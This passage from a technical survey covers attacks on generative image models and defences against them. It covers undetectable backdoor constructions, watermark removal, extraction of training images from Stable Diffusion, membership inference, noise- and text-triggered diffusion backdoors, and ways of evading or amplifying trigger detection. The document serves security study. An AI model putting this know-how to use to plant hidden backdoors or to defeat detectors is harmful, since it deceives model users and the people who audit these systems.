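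The defence work in these figures is concentrated on one problem rather than scarce. The 45% amounts to about 19 papers on privacy protection, compared with about 14 on inference and extraction. Attackers and defenders both studied poisoning and adversarial examples much less. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues had found seven papers on evasion attacks against GANs and variational autoencoders, six on membership inference, and one on model extraction. They expected most future work to be on defences.

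How Mohus and Li chose papers also affects the result. They required each paper to cover attacks, which tends to exclude work that only proposes a defence, although they admitted the 19 privacy papers. Their list of defences has no entry for watermarks or fingerprints, though Ong and colleagues' watermark and Yu and colleagues' artificial fingerprints both date from 2021. The search ended in August 2022, and 47 of the 86 papers were unpublished.

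Anyone who counts papers on GAN attacks by keyword may also include attacks that use GANs, such as those in the 2023 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks*. Including them would make GANs look more vulnerable than the evidence shows.

Publication bias also distorts the record. A failed attack on a known defence is harder to publish than a successful one and less conclusive, since it may only mean that the researchers didn't try hard enough. Suppose researchers retest 100 defences and break half of them, then publish 90% of the successful attacks but only 10% of the failed ones. Readers will see 45 broken defences and five that held, so the failure rate will appear to be 90% when it is really 50%.

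*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences from leading conferences. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other defences researchers tried and failed to break. The same paper predicts fewer independent retests of language-model defences, since the work is expensive and offers little reward. People may therefore keep trusting defences that nobody has independently tested.

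Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at the conference that met their criteria, not just those that looked weak, so their study is better evidence than a count of published failures. Seven of the nine defences failed wholly or partly, but nine classifier defences from one year are a small sample. The closest equivalents for GANs are Ganev and colleagues' audit of PATE-GAN and Yao and Juarez's attacks on attribution methods.

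### Proofs against the defender

Some attacks provably defeat whole classes of defence. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One version uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. The classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so the proof assumes only that forgery is infeasible.

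The same construction should work for a generator. A code of 512 numbers could carry a 512-bit signature in the numbers' last digits, and a valid signature would switch the generator to its hidden output. This would be a version of Rawat and colleagues' computation bypass. Someone inspecting the network would still see the extra path but could not work out a code that activates it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can see all the weights, assuming that certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. The proof applies to a simple kind of classifier that keeps part of its network fixed at random values and trains only the rest. The attacker chooses fixed values that look random but contain the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover a typical GAN generator, which learns the weights in all its layers, but this doesn't show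 that GANs are safe.

Testing may not show whether a classifier is robust, because one with a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a robust one. An attacker with the backdoor's key can alter any input to change the classifier's answer. But a defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as in Rawat and colleagues' tests on small images.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for watermarks in generated content. It calls a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. The attacker must be able to judge whether an output is still good and to make small random changes that often keep it good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats.

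The proof also assumes that these changes can eventually lead from any good output to almost any other. If this holds, the result after enough steps hardly depends on the starting image, and the detector is no more likely to find the mark than in an image that never had one. If the detector wrongly finds the mark in one of every 10,000 unmarked images, the attacker will fail about once in 10,000 attempts.

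This argument doesn't depend on the type of generator, so it covers marks in a GAN's images, including artificial fingerprints. It doesn't cover signatures in the weights or the forging of marks. Whether its assumptions hold depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs any convincing face can repaint one patch after another until the picture shows a different person. But if the attacker needs a fake photograph of a particular politician, they have to reject every change that spoils the likeness, and the remaining changes may not be enough to remove the mark.

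### A proof for the defender

Differential privacy's guarantee covers future attacks as well as known ones, so an attacker gains no advantage by acting after the defence is published. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the full method and has unlimited computing power. The watermark and backdoor proofs, by contrast, depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do or compute.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on correct code, which the public versions of PATE-GAN lacked, and on noise that nobody can predict. It also does not protect against other kinds of attack, such as backdoors and model extraction.

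## Which lessons carry over to diffusion models?

Most of the weaknesses found in GANs also appear in diffusion models, which seem to copy their training data more than GANs do. The attacks differ because a diffusion model learns directly from the training records, makes each image in many steps and often takes a text prompt.

### What changes for an attacker

During training, a program mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the model $f$ tries to predict the noise:

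$$\ell(x,t,\varepsilon) = \lVert \varepsilon - f(\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\ t)\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the time step, and $a_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. This loss tends to be lower for training images, so an attacker can use it just as well as leaked scores from a discriminator, which diffusion models don't have. A GAN's owner can publish the generator and keep the discriminator private, but anyone who has a diffusion model's weights can calculate its loss on any picture.

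The training images also shape the model more directly. A GAN's generator learns about them only through the discriminator, while a diffusion model practises restoring them. As Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain, a model that fitted its training set perfectly would reproduce it. Given a noisy picture $y$, such a model would predict a weighted average of the training images, with weights

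$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - \sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

Suppose there are two training images, with squared distances of 4 and 6 in this formula. If the noise has a variance of 1, the nearer image gets 73% of the weight. If the variance is 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%. As the noise shrinks, the average therefore approaches a single training image.

A diffusion model's many steps let an attacker choose the noise level that leaks the most information, or start from a half-noised picture. They also increase the computation needed to trace how a change in the input affects the final image. An attacker who knows an image's caption can use it as a text prompt to try to make the model reproduce the image. The prompt is also another place to put a backdoor trigger.

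### Copying the training data

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered training images from Stable Diffusion using only captions and generated pictures. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions that kept producing the same one. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images among the model's 160 million training images, generated 500 pictures for each, and flagged a caption if at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical.

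They found 94 close matches to training images by a strict pixel measure and 109 by eye, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Most of these images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and 58% showed a recognisable person.

Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues concluded that it memorised far more than Stable Diffusion, but their Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicates, which lowers that model's rate. Their test on unusual images is better evidence for the conclusion. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

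One study compared diffusion models with GANs by drawing about a million samples from each of seven public models trained on CIFAR-10 and searching the training set for near-copies. Someone without the training set could not run this search.

| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
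| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's diffusion model copied twice as many images as StyleGAN-ADA, which had the same FID. Nasr and colleagues also concluded that better generators memorise more. Among the GANs, this holds only loosely, since DiffBigGAN had the second-best FID but copied the second-fewest images.

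Diffusion models also leaked more than GANs under membership inference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack using shadow models identified about 50% of a diffusion model's training images and fewer than 30% of a GAN's, even though the attacker had the GAN's discriminator. This agrees with the gap that Sebag and colleagues found between private GANs and private diffusion models. The attack on diffusion models depended heavily on the noise level. It worked best between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000, because with less noise the prediction is easy for any image, and with more it is too hard for all of them.

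Some images are at risk of being copied whichever generator a developer chooses. In a separate test, diffusion models copied 1,280 CIFAR-10 images and a StyleGAN copied 361. The two sets had 244 images in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

### When does copying begin?

Bonnaire and colleagues trained small diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. The models began copying their training photographs only after about 300 steps per photograph, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. A developer with a large dataset therefore has a long period after image quality levels off in which to stop training before copying begins.

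A diffusion model may be vulnerable to membership inference even before it starts copying its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the model's loss on training images fell below its loss on other images before any copies appeared. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attack with a 1% false positive rate identified 7% of the training images early in training and nearly all of them later, while image quality was still improving.

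The dependence on dataset size increases the risk for people who adapt a public model to a handful of their own pictures and then share the result. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) considers an attacker who downloads the adapted model and the original, and uses both to try to recover those pictures.

Removing duplicate training images reduces copying but does not eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that newer systems, including some trained on deduplicated data, still produced partial copies, which keep most of a training image but change some details.

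Extracting training images no longer requires captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, add noise to a picture, have the model remove it, and repeat this thousands of times. Most pictures keep changing, but a memorised one keeps coming back. In one run on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the picture settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, then on another room with a white couch. Earlier research had traced both scenes to duplicated training images.

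The same method, applied to a CIFAR-10 model, found an image of a car that Nasr and colleagues had also extracted. An attacker must be able to add some noise to a picture and have the model remove it, but does not need the model's weights. An image-editing service that lets users set the strength of an edit may allow this.

### Can a developer remove a memorised image?

Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, look for the weights that respond to the caption of a memorised image and delete them. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 could still produce the image after this deletion. They searched for a new text embedding (the list of numbers the model converts a prompt into) that would make the model generate it again. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it.

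| Model | Copied with the original caption | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 98% | n/a |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The same search did not recover images that the model had never memorised, so it was not just making the model draw whatever picture it was given. Making the model draw an unmemorised image would take more than 500 search steps, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used 50. Their search requires a copy of the image, so it is more useful for checking a defence than for stealing unknown images.

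They report that memorised images are harder to bring back if the developer runs the search during fine-tuning and trains the model to resist whatever it finds. They also explain that much research still uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 because no other model has a comprehensive public list of memorised captions. Newer models train on more carefully cleaned data and memorise less, so these rates probably overstate the problem in current systems.

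*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes a defence that steers a diffusion model away from memorised images during generation. This suits developers who build on someone else's model and cannot repeat its training. However, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch such a defence off.

Differential privacy also works against membership inference on diffusion models. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on a model trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. The attacks reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.87 when the model was unprotected. With DP-SGD, the stronger attack lost its advantage at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and *DIME* describes DP-SGD as a complete defence.

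Differentially private training did not fully protect a diffusion model at an ε of 10, where Sebag and colleagues' attack still did better than guessing. Even when an attack fails, the private model may not make usable pictures. When Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, training broke down even at an ε of about 50.

### Backdoors in the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from noise the size of the whole picture, so an attacker can hide a trigger there. In the notation of Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, the attacker changes how noise is added to the hidden image during training:

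$$x^*_t = a(t)\,x^*_{t-1} + b(t)\,\delta + \sqrt{c(t)}\,\varepsilon$$

The trigger is $\delta$, and $a(t)$, $b(t)$ and $c(t)$ set how much of the picture, the trigger and the noise goes into each step. In ordinary training, $b(t)$ is zero. With the trigger term added, the hidden image gradually turns into noise that contains the trigger, and the model learns to reverse the process.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced an attack of this kind, BadDiffusion. In one example, a face generator produced a picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contained the outline of a pair of glasses. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough, and the attacker could start from a clean public model and fine-tune it briefly. As with ReD and the other attacks on finished GANs, the attacker has to change the training procedure as well as the data.

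*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gave the trigger its own schedule and let it produce a whole class of images as well as a single picture. When the target class was in the training data, the attack succeeded up to 96.9% of the time on faces. When the class was not in the training data, the success rate was above 98% in every case. The quality of images generated from ordinary noise hardly changed.

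Like triggers in a GAN's latent code, these triggers do little harm if the operator draws the noise. They can also be easy to notice. For example, a trigger might add 1 to every colour value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The average of the patch's 300 colour values has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.06, in ordinary noise, so the trigger shifts that average by about 17 standard deviations.

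Text triggers avoid both problems, because users write the prompts. Truong and Le describe attacks in which a single non-Latin character makes the model follow a different prompt. *BackdoorDM* describes a text-based attack that mislabels part of the training data without changing the training procedure, so someone who posts captioned pictures online might be able to carry it out.

### Finding the trigger, and hiding it again

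A diffusion model's many steps help the defender. If training adds a little of the trigger at every step, the model must remove a little at every generation step, which leaves a trace in its predictions. Elijah, the first defence to use this trace, searches for a pattern that produces the expected shift at the first denoising step, then checks whether noise with that pattern keeps producing the same image. TERD searches for a pattern by comparing the results from two noise samples, then tests whether the pattern itself looks like ordinary noise.

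Neither method requires the defender to know the hidden image, unlike Rawat and colleagues' search in GANs. But Truong and Le found that both work well only when the trigger is simple, such as a white square, and the model is heavily poisoned.

In *Parasite*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to evade such detection. It targets models that turn one picture into another, and hides the trigger in the input picture by slightly changing the strengths of its frequencies. The hidden signal is the picture the attacker wants the model to produce, such as a letter or a Chinese character, so the attacker can choose a new target after training. The attack succeeded 97.6–99.5% of the time on two versions of Stable Diffusion in the main test, and neither Elijah nor TERD detected it in any of the cases tested.

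The zero detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because both defences check the starting noise for a fixed pattern, while Parasite uses a signal in the picture that changes with the target. Chen, Pan and colleagues also report no control test with an older backdoor, which would have shown whether the defences worked in their set-up.

Parasite is also limited by how much the model changes the input. The hidden picture was clear at low edit strengths, began to blend into the background at medium ones, and disappeared above 0.8, where the model adds so much noise to the input that the signal is lost.

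Truong and Le's own method, PureDiffusion, looks for the trigger's trace at several steps instead of only the first. It also relies on a triggered model moving towards the same image whatever the noise. They report near-perfect detection, including of complicated triggers that Elijah and TERD missed, but only for triggers in the noise.

The same search helps attackers. The pattern it recovers sometimes works better than the attacker's original trigger, because the search finds whatever the model responds to most strongly. An attacker can therefore train a weak backdoor, run the search and adopt the improved trigger. Truong and Le report success rates of nearly 100% with as little as one twentieth of the training. An attacker could also use the search as a private test and keep adjusting a backdoor until the search fails to find the trigger, though Truong and Le did not measure this use.

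### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

DiffPure (2022) succeeded Defense-GAN, which replaced a picture with the nearest one that a GAN could make. DiffPure adds noise to a suspicious picture and has a diffusion model remove it before a classifier sees the result. This avoids Defense-GAN's search for the nearest picture, which could get stuck, and a diffusion model can reproduce a wider range of pictures than the GANs in the earlier tests.

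The noise alone does not erase an attacker's perturbation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each value by 0.03 and DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, each change is only a tenth as large as the noise. But someone who knew the pattern and combined the evidence from all the values would detect it at √3,072 × 0.1, or about 5.5 standard deviations. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model removing what remains of the perturbation along with the noise.

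DiffPure's first results had the same problem as Defense-GAN's, because an attacker has to calculate gradients through many denoising steps and the result changes with every random draw. Later evaluations adapted their attacks to DiffPure and measured lower robustness. The randomness also helps an attacker who can try again. If a picture fools the classifier on 30% of draws, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five submissions is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

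A purifier can also become a point of attack. Truong and Le warn that a backdoored diffusion model could compromise any system that uses it to clean inputs.

Some artists use perturbations defensively, adding them to their pictures before posting them so that a diffusion model fine-tuned on the pictures imitates their style poorly. Hönig and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods undo this protection. The same cleaning that removes an attacker's perturbation can remove an artist's, since neither is part of an ordinary picture. As with protected photographs of faces, the artist also has to choose a protection before the imitator chooses how to remove it.

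### Fast generators trained with an adversarial loss

The fast image generators described at the start combine diffusion and GAN training by having a student model learn from both a slow diffusion model and a discriminator. None of the extraction and backdoor experiments above used such a student, so they don't measure how often the weaknesses known from GANs appear in one. The likely risks have to be inferred from what is known about each kind of training.

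Some of the new attacks should be harder against few-step students. For example, a student that works in four steps, at time steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, has learned to handle only one noise level in the range where Nasr and colleagues' attack worked best. Sharma and Martiniani's method needs a partly noised picture, but a one-step student starts from pure noise every time, so nothing would carry over from one round to the next.

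A student model that learns to match its teacher's images for the same captions would probably still reproduce the images its teacher memorised. Webster found that some memorised images appear almost complete after a single denoising step. If the student's discriminator is trained on real images, an attacker who obtains that discriminator may also be able to use LOGAN's attack.

Whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to its student probably depends on where it is. In Rawat and colleagues' tests on small GANs, training a new generator on the old one's ordinary outputs removed the hidden image. Training a student on ordinary noise might likewise remove a backdoor whose trigger is in the noise, though some of the hidden response could remain if the student starts from the teacher's weights. A backdoor in the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, would pass to any student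 that reuses the encoder unchanged.
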